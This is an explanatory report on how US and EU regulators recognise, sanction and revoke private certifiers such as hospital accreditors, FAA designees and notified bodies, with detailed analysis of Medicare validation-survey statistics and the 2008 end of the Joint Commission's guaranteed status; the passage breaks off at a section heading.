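# What happens when regulators revoke or refuse recognition of private certifiers

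## How states recognise private certifiers and how they withdraw recognition

A private certifier is a person or organisation outside government that judges whether someone else meets a standard. For example, accreditors inspect hospitals, doctors examine pilots, and auditors check batches of renewable fuel. Recognition is the legal act by which a state gives such a judgment official effect. A recognised certifier does work that a public inspector would otherwise do, and its approval can determine whether a hospital receives public money or a medical device goes on sale. States also put certifiers on probation, limit what they may certify, suspend them or withdraw recognition entirely. Some recent laws, including California's SB 813 of 2026, extend this model to private evaluators of advanced AI systems.

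### Why states delegate, and who pays

By 2012, US federal agencies were relying on private assessors to check imported food, children's products, medical devices, mobile phones and workplace electrical equipment. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains the growth of this practice in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). The first reason it gives is that agencies had more and more firms and products to oversee, without staff to match. Private assessors can also bring expertise that an agency lacks, visit more often, and work in countries where the agency has no inspectors. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (2012), in which the legal scholar McAllister argues for wider use of private auditors, also starts from agencies' lack of resources to detect non-compliance.

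Private certification can also be faster than public inspection. An American hospital that wants payment from Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, must show that it meets federal health and safety conditions. It can wait for a free inspection by a state agency or pay a private accreditor. The Louisiana Department of Health's *Hospital (Accrediting Organizations)* page says applicants may find the fee worth paying, because government inspectors work through a prioritised list and waiting has its own cost. In 2003, 4,671 of the country's 5,585 hospitals were accredited, according to the National Health Policy Forum's *Hospital Oversight in Medicare*. State agencies spent most of their inspection capacity on nursing homes, which could not use private accreditation in place of a public inspection.

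A persistent weakness of this arrangement is that the organisation being inspected usually chooses and pays its inspector. A certifier that fails too many clients may lose them to a more lenient rival. The regulator relies on the certifier's judgment but is not its customer. The fees can be small. According to the National Health Policy Forum, the main hospital accreditor, whose approval gives hospitals a route into Medicare, charged $6,250 for a small hospital and an average of about $26,000 for a large one for the three years from 2005.

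Some certifiers also sell advice on how to pass. In *Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs) and Preventing AO Conflicts of Interest* (2026), the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, describes accreditors offering mock inspections with written findings, reviews of a facility's policies, and help fixing weak areas. Some accreditors told CMS that internal firewalls keep this business apart from accreditation, but CMS doubted that firewalls were enough. In 2024 it proposed to bar accreditors from selling advice to a facility before its first inspection, in the twelve months before a repeat inspection, or in response to a complaint. Its final rule on conflicts of interest takes effect in June 2027 and, as MLO's *CMS Administrator Dr. Mehmet Oz* (2026) reports, covers nine accreditors. Limits on consulting remove only part of the conflict of interest,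 because facilities still pay accreditors for ordinary inspections.

Private certification can be reliable even when the certified party pays for it. *Competitive Third-Party Regulation* (2014) examines fire safety and kosher food, where private certification has proved reliable although political opposition and thin resources had frustrated government efforts. The article treats that reliability as dependent on particular conditions, and much of the policy debate is about how a regulator can create them. ACUS suggests requiring certifiers to disclose conflicts of interest, or requiring firms to change certifier after a set number of assessments. McAllister wanted agencies to take on "auditing the auditors". Such audits need a sanction behind them, and a regulator that does not pay the certifier cannot take its business elsewhere, so its sanction is to withdraw recognition.

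### Whose decision it is in law

Recognition takes several legal forms, which are better distinguished by whose decision the certifier's judgment legally counts as than by their names. ACUS notes that agencies generally cannot or do not hand over their regulatory authority. They assign technical tasks to certifiers and rely on the results, though how much they rely on them varies considerably.

Deeming means treating a facility as compliant with the law because a recognised accreditor has approved it. The government makes the legal decision, but the accreditor's verdict largely determines it. Under the Social Security Act's *Effect of Accreditation* provision, once the Secretary of Health and Human Services finds that a national accreditor's approval demonstrates compliance with Medicare's conditions, the Secretary "shall treat" most types of facility with that approval as meeting them. The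 Code of Federal Regulations' *General rules for a CMS-approved accreditation program for providers and suppliers* (2015) has softer wording, in which the accreditor "may recommend" deemed status and CMS "may deem" the facility compliant. Under either wording, CMS exercises most of its judgment when it decides whether to trust the accreditor. An accredited hospital therefore needs only one private inspection for both the accreditor's certificate and Medicare.

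Under designation, a private person acts as the agency's representative. The United States Code's *Issuance of certificates* section lets the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegate to a qualified private person both the inspection needed for a certificate and the issuing of the certificate. A pilot gets a medical certificate from a doctor whom the FAA has designated as an aviation medical examiner. The decision is legally the FAA's. Anyone affected by it can ask the FAA to reconsider, and the FAA can also do so on its own initiative. The FAA must change or reverse a decision that it finds unreasonable or unwarranted. Companies can also hold designations, as Boeing does.

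A regulator can let private verification protect the people who rely on it without being bound by the verifier's findings. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's fuel programme, refiners must show that enough renewable fuel has been used, and they do so with tradable credits that fuel producers generate. After several cases of fraudulent credits, the EPA (2014) allowed independent auditors to verify credits under plans that the agency had approved. The agency can still find a verified credit invalid. If it does, the auditor's verification gives a buyer who used the credit and meets certain conditions a defence against civil liability. Separate rules determine who must replace the credit with a valid one.

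In the European Union, a notified body is a private certifier that a member state has authorised to assess products under EU law. Manufacturers of many medical devices must involve one before they can put on the CE mark and sell the product. According to a Council of the European Union document, 51 notified bodies are designated under the medical device regulation. A notified body makes its own certification decisions and issues certificates in its own name. If it issued a certificate wrongly, Article 46 of *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017) obliges the national authority that oversees it to require the body to suspend or withdraw that certificate.

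These differences shape what a regulator can do when it loses confidence in a certifier. The FAA can overturn a designee's individual decisions without removing the designee. A European authority has to act through the notified body or through the national regulators who police devices on the market. If the EPA removes an auditor, that does not settle whether the credits the auditor checked are valid.

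### Degrees of withdrawal

Regulators have a range of measures short of ending recognition, and each differs in what the certifier may still do the next morning.

The mildest measure is a correction plan, under which the certifier keeps its full powers but must fix stated faults by a deadline. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Ongoing review of accrediting organizations*, the US Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services can open a formal review when it has evidence that an accreditor's programme falls substantially short of the rules. The opening notice must describe the instances, rates or patterns of non-compliance, list the possible sanctions, and set a correction period of no more than 180 days.

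Conditional recognition is stricter, because the certifier keeps its recognition only if it makes the corrections or observes stated limits. The hospital rules call this probation. It lasts up to 180 days, inspections continue as before, and CMS must issue a written decision within 60 days of its end. If the accreditor applies for renewal during probation, any approval is conditional while probation lasts.

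A regulator can narrow a certifier's scope, removing some functions and leaving others. FAA staff can reduce a designee's authority with a written justification, and a European authority can restrict a notified body's designation or withdraw part of it. A regulator can also use a narrower scope to return authority to a certifier. The FAA's *Boeing Airworthiness Certificates* (2025) statement describes Boeing and the agency issuing certificates for some aircraft in alternate weeks.

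Suspension temporarily stops a certifier's work but allows for reinstatement. Under the FAA's *Order 8000.95D*, its manual for managing designees, a suspended designee must stop work at once. The grounds range from poor performance to a missed meeting or a failed training test. If the designee has not corrected the problem within 180 days, the order directs the managing official to begin termination. European law allows a suspension of up to one year, renewable once. The term "suspension" can therefore mean either a holding measure while the regulator investigates or a sanction in its own right.

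A regulator refuses recognition when it declines to grant or renew it. CMS approves hospital accreditors for at most six years at a time, and an accreditor that wants to continue must apply again and show that it still qualifies. The main practical difference with revocation is that the regulator must make the case for ending the term early. Regulators can also refuse first-time applicants. CMS reports that it sent several recent first applications back repeatedly because the applicants had left out information on matters such as their finances or had inspection procedures that did not appear to be in operation.

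Revocation ends a recognition that is still in force. When CMS withdraws recognition from a hospital accreditor, it must publish its reasons, and the withdrawal takes effect 60 days later, though the agency can act immediately if continued approval puts patients in immediate jeopardy or is a significant hazard to public health. The FAA has much more discretion, because by statute it may rescind a delegation at any time for any reason its head considers appropriate. The EPA can "revoke or void" an auditor's approved plan, according to the regulation reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Quality assurance plan*. In ordinary legal usage, to void an approval is to treat it as never having existed, which is harsher than ending it from the date of the decision.

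Finally, the legislature can change the statute that grants recognition. This is sometimes the only remedy, because an agency cannot revoke recognition that the law guarantees. The Joint Commission, the largest US hospital accreditor, had guaranteed recognition until a 2008 Act provided that the Secretary "may recognize" it on set terms. That wording appears in a note to the United States Code section on the effect of accreditation. A change of statute is the most far-reaching measure because no later official can undo it, but it does not necessarily harm the certifier most, since the certifier may continue to work under the new terms.

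Few regulators have all of these measures, and none has to try them in order. The hospital rules do not provide for suspension, but they let CMS act against one accreditation programme at a time, so an accreditor could lose recognition for its hospital programme and keep it for its hospice programme. European law bases the choice of measure on "the seriousness of the failure". The EU used the same wording for the bodies that check the cybersecurity of digital products, in the article reproduced as Better Regulation's *Changes to notifications* (2024).

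### The certifier and the certificate

Withdrawing recognition from a certifier is different from withdrawing a certificate from someone it has certified. The two are easy to confuse in news reports, where either may appear as a "loss of accreditation".

When CMS withdraws its approval of an accreditor, this withdrawal of recognition affects every hospital that relied on the accreditor, including those with no deficiencies. Two other actions affect a single hospital and are not withdrawals of recognition. An accreditor may drop a hospital that fails its standards, and the state agency must then carry out a full review under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Loss of accreditation* (2015). CMS may also find serious deficiencies at a hospital and remove its deemed status while leaving the accreditor's approval in place.

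Government decisions about facilities and about their accreditors are connected. If government inspectors keep finding serious failings in hospitals that an accreditor has just passed, the failings begin to count against the accreditor. In 2024 CMS also proposed that when a facility is expelled from Medicare, its accreditor should cancel its accreditation within five business days of learning of the expulsion.

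### Four questions, and a hard case

Withdrawals in hospitals, aviation and fuel markets differ so much in their legal details that comparing them requires a common set of questions. Four are enough: what triggered the action, what evidence supported it, who took over the work, and what happened to the certificates the certifier had already issued.

The event that prompts a regulator to act, such as a crash or a newspaper investigation, may prove little about the certifier, so the trigger for a withdrawal and the evidence for it need to be considered separately. A withdrawal does not always imply fault. The FAA divides terminations of its designees into those "for cause", such as dishonesty or poor work, and those "not for cause". The second group includes cases where the agency no longer needs the designee or where its own staff lack the time, money or technical knowledge to supervise one.

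Withdrawing recognition also affects the certifier's clients. Under hospital rules, a facility moves to a rival accreditor, or to the state agency if it does not apply to a rival in time. European rules rely on another notified body agreeing to take responsibility. In both systems, existing certificates or deemed status can remain valid for some months under certain conditions. Without that grace period, a regulator could not punish a certifier without leaving its clients uncertified.

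Under these definitions, a certifier that resigns while under investigation has not had its recognition revoked, because the certifier ended the recognition itself and the state made no finding. For example, an examiner under FAA investigation for possible false statements might offer to give up the designation. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification of Representatives* lists the holder's own written request and a finding of poor performance as two of the ways a designation ends. After either one, the examiner can no longer certify anybody.

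Under the FAA's manual, a medical examiner who voluntarily surrenders a designation may apply again later, but the agency will not consider an applicant it has previously terminated for cause. An examiner who expects to be terminated therefore has a reason to surrender first. Designees can no longer do so once they have been notified of a suspension pending termination for cause. Those who are only under investigation can still surrender and leave with a clean record, apart from an official's note on whether they were in good standing.

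Other systems label voluntary exits differently. When a notified body decides to stop work, the European Union's regulation requires the authority to withdraw its designation, so the register shows a "withdrawal" even if the body did nothing wrong. CMS uses the term "voluntary termination" when an accreditor closes its own programme. A count of formal revocations will therefore miss some certifiers who left under pressure, and a count of withdrawals will include some who merely retired. A surrender under investigation should be classed separately, with the investigation recorded as the trigger and the evidence marked as untested. The label makes little difference to clients. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a hospital keeps its deemed status for 180 days whether its accreditor resigned or was removed, provided that it applies to another accreditor within 60 days of the notice and tells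 the state agency that it has done so.

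## Evidence that a certifier is missing failures

A high pass rate is weak evidence about a certifier, because an accreditor that approves nearly every hospital may be lenient or may be inspecting good hospitals. To tell which, a regulator needs inspectors who do not work for the accreditor to judge the same facilities. CMS commissioned such second inspections for many years. The results show that accreditors missed large numbers of serious failings. They also show how much the measured failure rate depends on who inspects and how the regulator calculates it.

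### How the second inspection works

CMS calls the second inspection a validation survey. Under the traditional method, CMS picked a sample of accredited hospitals, and state inspectors fully inspected each one within 60 days of the accreditor's visit. According to CMS's *Medicare Program; Strengthening Oversight of Accrediting Organizations (AOs)* (2026), the final rule that replaces this method from June 2027, the state inspectors did not know what the accreditor had found. They checked each hospital against Medicare's health and safety conditions, which cover areas such as nursing, infection control and the building. A serious deficiency is a breach of one of these conditions that substantially limits the hospital's capacity to give adequate care or harms patients' health and safety.

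Comparing the two inspections takes judgment, because a hospital can change in 60 days and an accreditor's standards do not correspond exactly to Medicare's. CMS had two experts in the relevant field, such as nurses for patient care or engineers for buildings, review each serious deficiency that the state reported. They searched the accreditor's findings for a comparable one. If there was none, they considered whether they could reasonably conclude that the problem had existed when the accreditor visited. A fire extinguisher several months overdue for its check would already have been overdue at that visit, but a blocked exit might be new. CMS also met the accreditor to discuss disputed findings. The experts had no written protocol for this process.

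### What GAO found in 2004

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, used these comparisons to assess the Joint Commission. In 2002 the Joint Commission accredited 82% of the hospitals in Medicare, and those hospitals received about $98 billion of the $109 billion it spent on inpatient care. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) covers 500 of these hospitals, which state inspectors visited in fiscal years 2000 to 2002.

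The state inspectors found serious deficiencies at 157 of the 500 hospitals, or 31%. The Joint Commission had made a comparable finding at 34 of the 157 and had missed the deficiencies at the other 123. The states reported 241 individual deficiencies in total, of which the Joint Commission had missed 167, or 69%.

Of the 167 missed deficiencies, 87 concerned the physical environment, which includes fire safety. At one Alabama hospital, state inspectors found exits without emergency lighting and a sprinkler system that had not had its annual inspection. GAO suggested that differences in method might explain the large number. State agencies generally inspected fire safety separately, while the Joint Commission combined a building tour with the hospital's self-assessment. A hospital that found faults drew up a correction plan for the Joint Commission to approve. As long as the hospital kept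 to the plan, the Joint Commission's inspectors did not record the outstanding faults. The Joint Commission may therefore have known about some of the "missed" fire hazards and left them off its list as a matter of policy.

That explanation does not extend to patient care, where the Joint Commission missed 80 of 134 serious deficiencies, or about 60%. It missed one of the ten deficiencies in the organisation of medical staff and nine of the ten in patients' rights. At a Texas hospital in 2000, it missed that the hospital was not preparing and giving drugs as the law required and was poorly supervising nurses it did not employ directly.

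State inspectors had 22 conditions to check at each of 500 hospitals, so the 241 deficiencies were failures on only about 2% of 11,000 checks. The Joint Commission and CMS both pointed to this figure. It is compatible with the finding that 31% of hospitals had a serious deficiency, since failing one condition was enough to put a hospital in that group. GAO also cautioned that its percentages described the sample and could not be projected to all accredited hospitals. The hospitals had unequal chances of selection, and CMS did not randomly choose which of them would get the type of inspection that allowed a comparison.

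### Two rates from the same data

The 123 missed hospitals were 78% of the 157 hospitals where the state found serious deficiencies, and 24.6% of all 500 hospitals in the sample. CMS used the second percentage as its official measure and called it the rate of disparity.

The disparity rate equals the share of hospitals that the state found deficient multiplied by the accreditor's miss rate, which here is 0.314 × 0.783, or 0.246. An accreditor's disparity rate therefore falls when its inspectors get better at finding problems, but it also falls when hospitals improve or when state inspectors report fewer problems.

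Under the regulations of the time, an accreditor with a rate of 20% or more faced a review of its recognition, possibly followed by a year's probation and then removal. GAO's figures put the Joint Commission's rate at about 27% in 2000, 24% in 2001 and 22% in 2002. CMS could not act on these rates because a statute then guaranteed the Joint Commission's recognition.

An accreditor could also do worse than the Joint Commission and stay under the threshold. In the regulation's worked example, reproduced by CustomsMobile, a website that mirrors federal rules, the state finds 60 deficient facilities in 200 inspections, and the accreditor has found 22 of them. The disparity rate is (60 − 22)/200, or 19%, which would have passed, although the accreditor missed nearly two-thirds of the deficient facilities. GAO took a more extreme case from a 2002 analysis by the American Institutes of Research.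 If the state finds 14 deficient hospitals in a sample of 79 and the accreditor has found none, the rate is (14 − 0)/79, or 18%, so the accreditor still passes despite missing every deficient hospital.

| Case | Inspected | Deficient according to the state | Also found by the accreditor | Miss rate | Disparity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission, 2000–2002 | 500 | 157 | 34 | 78% | 25% |
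| Example in the regulation | 200 | 60 | 22 | 63% | 19% |
| Accreditor that finds nothing | 79 | 14 | 0 | 100% | 18% |
| GAO example, half of hospitals deficient | 200 | 100 | 30 | 70% | 35% |
| GAO example, a quarter deficient | 200 | 50 | 15 | 70% | 18% |

The accreditors in the last two rows are equally skilled, each finding 30% of the deficient hospitals. Only the first would face a review, because fewer of the second's hospitals are deficient. When the state finds fewer than 20% of hospitals deficient, no accreditor can reach the threshold for review, however poor its inspections.

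The disparity rate is still useful for estimating how many accredited hospitals have a serious problem that their accreditor missed, which is what a patient or a Medicare official might most want to know. It is much less suitable for judging whether an accreditor is competent. GAO recommended that CMS change the measure and also look at others, such as the proportion of hospitals with serious deficiencies.

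A CMS official told GAO that the agency had set the 20% threshold at a level it believed Congress would find acceptable, and had not derived it from empirical evidence.

### The Joint Commission's reply

The Joint Commission objected strongly to GAO's statistics, though not to its main recommendation that Congress give CMS the same authority over the Joint Commission as over other accreditors. The Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, wrote that GAO had counted the deficiencies that states found and the Joint Commission did not, but left out those that the Joint Commission found and the states did not. Hospitals often fix the problems an accreditor reports before state inspectors arrive, so the comparison omits those successes. In the extreme case, if an accreditor got every hospital to correct every fault and the state later found a single new problem, the accreditor's miss rate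 would be 100%.

This is a sound criticism of the 78% figure. If the Joint Commission had found serious deficiencies at 100 of the other hospitals in the sample, and all 100 had corrected them in time, it would have caught 134 of 257 deficient hospitals, for a miss rate of 48%. The disparity rate would still be 24.6%, because the 123 missed hospitals and the 500 inspections would be unchanged. The criticism weakens the inference that the Joint Commission overlooked most deficient hospitals, but it does not account for the 123 where CMS's experts thought the problem had probably been there for the Joint Commission to find.

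O'Leary also pointed to differences in timing, in how inspectors interpreted the conditions, and in the fire code. The states applied a 1985 version of the code, while the Joint Commission used a newer one. CMS agreed that this could account for some disagreements but, according to GAO, had considered it when deciding what the Joint Commission had missed. Finally, O'Leary noted that the number of sampled hospitals that state inspectors found in breach of the fire code fell from 43 to 25 between two of CMS's annual reports, while the disparity rate fell only slightly. He argued that if accreditation aims to make buildings safer, a measure of disagreement between inspectors will not show its success. GAO replied that it had set out to assess only how well the Joint Commission detected breaches of Medicare's conditions, not its overall performance.

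### How reliable are the state inspectors?

Both rates depend on the state's findings being correct, and there is good reason to doubt that they are. Between 2000 and 2002, inspectors in California, Illinois and Ohio found serious deficiencies in more than 45% of their validation surveys, while inspectors in Florida and New York found them in fewer than 10% and Louisiana's found none. Each of these states carried out at least 15 surveys.

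Some of this spread may come from real differences between hospitals, and some from chance, since 15 is a small number. But GAO had found similar variation in earlier work on nursing facilities and home health agencies, and had concluded that state inspectors might be understating serious problems there. If they were doing the same in hospitals, the Joint Commission's 123 misses were an undercount, because problems that both it and the state overlooked would not have been counted.

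Because inspectors in some states reported deficiencies more often than in others, the national rate partly measured where the inspections took place. An accreditor working only in Florida could never have reached the 20% threshold at the rate Florida's inspectors reported deficiencies. In a state where inspectors found 45% of hospitals deficient, the same accreditor would have reached it by missing a little under half of the deficient ones.

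Small samples added to the uncertainty. CMS had aimed to check about 5% of the Joint Commission's hospitals each year, but it cut the target to about 1%, from 227 surveys in 2002 to 75 in 2003 and 72 in 2004. It planned to use 17 of the 72 for mid-cycle inspections, leaving as few as 55 for judging the accreditor. If those 55 had produced a disparity rate of 25%, the true rate could, given sampling error, have been between about 14% and 36%, so CMS could not have said with confidence whether the accreditor was above or below the threshold. A state checking AI evaluators would have even less data, because they may assess only a few systems a year.

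CMS told GAO that returning to a 5% sample would cost $2.6 million to $4.8 million a year. It agreed in principle with GAO's three recommendations on sampling and measurement, but GAO later closed them all as not implemented. CMS cited a lack of funding and said statistical refinements would not help while the samples stayed so small.

### The rates in 2019

CMS increased the number of validation surveys it commissioned across all types of facility from 90 in 2007 to 315 in 2019. Its description of the calculation also became stricter, so that one missed serious deficiency made the whole inspection count as a disparity, even if the accreditor had caught other problems at the same facility. The most recent figures in its 2026 rule are averages for fiscal year 2019 across all the accreditors CMS had approved.

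| Type of facility | Disparity rate, 2019 | Change from 2018, in percentage points | Validation surveys | Accredited facilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 42% | −5 | 99 | 3,332 |
| Psychiatric hospitals | 45% | +7 | 20 | 466 |
| Critical access hospitals (small, mostly rural) | 46% | +5 | 13 | 449 |
| Home health agencies | 8% | −11 | 84 | 4,034 |
| Hospices | 19% | +3 | 32 | 2,458 |
| Outpatient surgery centres | 34% | −7 | 67 | 1,803 |

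The 42% disparity rate for hospitals was well above the 25% of 2000 to 2002, but that does not prove that accreditors had become worse. The stricter count would raise the rate by itself, and the later average covers several accreditors. State inspectors also found serious deficiencies in a larger share of the hospitals they visited. An accreditor is counted as missing a deficiency only where the state finds one, so that share must have been at least 42%, compared with 31% in the earlier period. Either hospitals were breaching more conditions or inspectors were reporting more breaches.

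The disparity rates for the smaller categories are based on so few inspections that a single case can shift them by several percentage points. The 46% rate for critical access hospitals comes from six disparities in 13 inspections. The 19% rate for hospices comes from six in 32, and one more disparity would have raised it to 22%.

CMS cut back these inspections during the COVID-19 emergency in 2020 and has not resumed them. Since then it has had no new comparison of accreditors' and state inspectors' findings on a representative sample of facilities.

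### From repeat inspections to direct observation

In 2018, CMS began testing a different approach. State inspectors accompanied the accreditor's team and watched it work, instead of inspecting the hospital after the team had left. They observed 30 inspections in 17 states between June 2018 and August 2019, including 11 at general hospitals and 10 at outpatient surgery centres.

The observers found problems that a disparity rate does not show. Some accreditors kept to a fixed timetable for each part of the inspection even when they found something that needed more investigation. Some relied on yes-or-no checklists, which CMS thought could miss subtle problems throughout a facility. Inspectors sometimes accepted a spoken assurance from staff without checking it against documents or their own observation. In a memo to state agencies and accreditors, CMS (2026) added that accreditors had let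 facilities choose periods when no inspection would take place or had given them advance notice. These practices could plausibly explain why an accreditor would miss what a state inspector finds, and the accreditor could correct them.

CMS resumed the pilot in October 2023 with observers from a national contractor. In February 2024 it proposed to use both methods permanently and to calculate a separate rate for each. The existing measure would have become the outcome disparity rate. The process disparity rate would come from direct observation. It is the percentage of the Medicare conditions the accreditor should have examined that observers did not see it examine. An accreditor that covers 75 out of 100 has a rate of 25%.

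The final rule of June 2026 keeps only the process rate. CMS withdrew the outcome disparity rate and removed the 60-day repeat inspection from the regulations. Most commenters on the validation proposals had urged CMS to phase out or abandon the repeat inspections. They argued that two full inspections within 60 days burdened facilities, and that the comparison was unfair because the facility might have changed between them. CMS agreed, and concluded that direct observation was the most effective way to measure an accreditor's performance.

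Observation removes the problem of timing, since both teams see the hospital on the same day. But the process rate measures only whether inspectors examined a subject, not whether they noticed a problem. By CMS's definition, a team could examine every condition, wrongly conclude that all was well, and score a perfect 0%. The observers may disagree with the accreditor's findings, and CMS settles any disagreement the two sides cannot resolve, but those disagreements do not affect the rate. The 2024 proposal would have shown process and outcome rates in a grid, so that CMS could identify an accreditor that followed the procedure and still missed deficiencies. With the outcome rate gone, the main remaining evidence of missed deficiencies comes from inspections that follow complaints, which show individual failures but are not a representative sample.

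Inspectors may also work more carefully when someone is watching. CMS had worried that accreditors would send their best inspectors to observed visits, and reports that the pilot eased this concern because the same inspectors seldom reappeared. That does not show whether ordinary inspectors behave differently under observation. GAO raised this problem in 2004 about the Joint Commission's trial of its new inspection method. Head-office observers accompanied every inspector in the trial, and five of the 18 hospitals received only conditional accreditation or a preliminary denial, compared with 13 of 1,524 under the old method. The new method may have been better, and the hospitals were not a random sample, but GAO thought the observers' presence might have influenced the inspectors. It had seen signs of the same effect among state nursing home inspectors in 1999.

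The 2026 rule requires that neither the accreditor nor the facility be told in advance about an observed inspection. This would stop an accreditor from choosing a special team, but the team could still take more care once the observers arrive. The requirement may also be hard to meet. In the pilot, CMS had to tell accreditors in advance so that the two teams could enter together, and accreditors often changed or cancelled dates within a day or two of the visit. CMS has said it may have to use some discretion in enforcing the requirement.

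### What remains of the threshold

Until the new provisions take effect, the Code of Federal Regulations lists the disparity rate as one element of CMS's continuing review of each accreditor. Afterwards, an accreditor will have to submit a correction plan if its direct-observation scores fall below "an acceptable performance threshold established by CMS". This threshold replaces an arbitrary number, but CMS has not yet stated the new figure, and the rule does not explain how CMS will choose it. An accreditor that wants to contest a poor score will therefore have no published standard in the regulation to cite.

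An accreditor that scores poorly has ten business days to send CMS a plan that sets out what it will do, by when, how it will monitor progress and who is responsible. CMS can publish the plan. Until now, CMS had handled such problems in conversation or by letter. One commenter objected that publication would expose accreditors to lawsuits and put off potential clients. CMS replied that facilities should be able to consider an accreditor's performance when they choose one.

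Other parts of the rule should make future comparisons easier to interpret. Accreditors must include the wording of Medicare's conditions in their own standards, use inspection methods comparable to the government's, and have their inspectors take the same online courses as state inspectors. Differences in standards and training will then be less likely to explain why two inspectors reach different conclusions. CMS was still working out the technical details of having accreditors automatically send it every inspection report, so it dropped that proposal. It can still ask for reports, but it will not have a complete set in which to look for patterns, such as an accreditor that almost never reports a particular kind of failing.

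### An experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat

Hospital validation surveys show that inspectors disagree, but not why. An accreditor might miss deficiencies because its methods are poor, or because the hospital pays its fee and would prefer not to hear about them. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues tested the second explanation in an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

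Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a yearly pollution audit, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Researchers working with the state's pollution regulator randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a reformed system for two years. Under that system, auditors were assigned to plants at random and received a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technical staff went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the auditors' measurements, which the researchers called back-checking. In the second year, part of an auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the back-checks.

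The ordinary system produced largely false reports. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust in the air), when the true figure was 59%. Their readings clustered just below the legal limit, which honest measurement would be unlikely to produce. Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations relative to plants in the ordinary system, and most of the reduction came from the plants with the highest emissions.

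Random assignment makes this stronger evidence about causes than the hospital data, because the two groups of plants differed only by chance before the experiment began. But the researchers introduced the main changes together, so the results do not show how much of the effect came from central payment and how much from random allocation or back-checks. Pollution is also easier to check than hospital care. A technician can put a probe into the same chimney a few days later and compare the readings, whereas two inspectors may disagree in good faith about whether nurses have adequate supervision.

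Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at plants in the reformed system but continued to misreport readings at the others. The back-checks would have given the regulator ample grounds to remove those auditors for false reporting. But they could evidently measure pollution accurately when rewarded for it, and any replacements whom the plants chose and paid would have faced the same pressure to report that the plants were compliant.

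## Conditional recognition: how the Joint Commission lost its guaranteed status

Until 2008, CMS could not have removed the Joint Commission from hospital accreditation, whatever its validation surveys showed. Congress had written the Joint Commission's role into the 1965 law that created Medicare, and only Congress could change that. In July 2008, Congress ended this guarantee and, after a transition period, required the Joint Commission to have CMS's approval for a fixed term, as its competitors did. The Joint Commission obtained that approval in November 2009.

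### The 1965 guarantee

Under the 1965 statute, a hospital with Joint Commission accreditation met Medicare's conditions. Congress later allowed the government to approve other accreditors and to accept accreditation for other kinds of facility. By September 1999, according to GAO, there were nine approved accreditors across five categories. They had to reapply periodically, and the Health Care Financing Administration, as CMS was then called, could put them on probation and withdraw its approval. But the Joint Commission's hospital programme never had to reapply, and the agency had no power to withdraw its status.

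The exemption covered only that programme. The Joint Commission had gone through the ordinary approval process to accredit home health agencies in 1993, laboratories in 1995, outpatient surgery centres in 1996 and hospices in 1999, and the agency could have ended any of those approvals. But accreditation mattered most for hospitals. About 77% of them used it to qualify for Medicare in 1999, compared with less than 11% of facilities in every other category.

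The agency could still commission validation surveys of the Joint Commission's hospitals and report the results to Congress each year. The health department's inspector general, whose findings GAO summarised, found that these reports usually arrived years late. The inspector general also found that the Joint Commission's inspections were collegial and so tightly structured that they left little room for probing. Few were unannounced, and complaints got little attention. Between May 1995 and June 1998, 99% of the hospitals it inspected fell into two of its five accreditation levels.

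### Failed bills and the 2008 act

*OIG's report on JCAHO likely to stir Congress* (1999) reported that Pete Stark, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for Medicare, had introduced a bill in June 1999 to reduce conflicts of interest at accreditors. In 2004, GAO found that the Joint Commission missed most of the serious deficiencies that states found. Stark and the Republican senator Charles Grassley then introduced bills to give CMS the same authority over the Joint Commission as it had over rival accreditors.

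The Joint Commission did not dispute the change itself. Its vice president for public policy, Margaret VanAmringe, told Relias Media's *Bill would increase CMS' authority over JCAHO* that the Joint Commission had always behaved as if the government had this authority, so inspections would not change. But VanAmringe said it would be very hard to prove that the Joint Commission's standards matched Medicare's, because Medicare's dated from 1984 and the two systems measured quality so differently. The Joint Commission asked Congress to wait until CMS had modernised its standards. VanAmringe said that if Congress did not wait, the Joint Commission would need twelve to eighteen months to apply.

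Sidney Wolfe of the consumer group Public Citizen thought the bills did too little. He wanted state agencies to inspect hospitals, and he wanted the Joint Commission to have no say over Medicare money. Stark had no such plan and expected the Joint Commission to remain the main accreditor.

Congress did not pass the 2004 bills. The change came four years later in section 125 of the *Medicare Improvements for Patients and Providers Act of 2008*, which Congress enacted over President Bush's veto. Most of the act concerned other matters, such as doctors' fees and supplementary insurance, so the override vote is little evidence of how strongly members felt about accreditation. The Joint Commission supported the intention of the change, according to MDedge's *Joint Commission Now Under CMS Oversight*.

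### The transition

The act applied to accreditations that the Joint Commission granted from 15 July 2010, two years after enactment. Earlier accreditations remained valid until they expired, so if CMS had refused to recognise the Joint Commission, the effect on hospitals would have been gradual. A hospital that received a three-year accreditation in June 2010, for example, could have relied on it until June 2013. The ordinary rules allow only 180 days after a withdrawal.

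In September 2008, CMS approved a new hospital accreditor, the Norwegian certification company Det Norske Veritas (DNV), according to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS approves Joint Commission's hospital deeming authority*. Until then, the Joint Commission's only private competitor in accrediting hospitals had been the American Osteopathic Association, approved since 1966. The 2008 act probably did not cause DNV's entry, because DNV had very likely applied before the act passed. CMS must invite public comment before it decides on an application, and it has up to 210 days to decide once the application is complete.

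It is unclear how much business the Joint Commission lost as a result. The HHS Office of Inspector General put its share at about 80% of Medicare hospitals in the late 1990s, GAO at 82% in 2002, and AORN's *Joint Commission Must Reapply for Hospital Deeming Authority* at 88% of the nation's hospitals in 2008. These figures may not count the same hospitals, so its share was not necessarily rising before DNV arrived. A later decline would be evidence of competition, which the law already allowed, rather than of the effect of CMS's new power.

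### A probation before the main application

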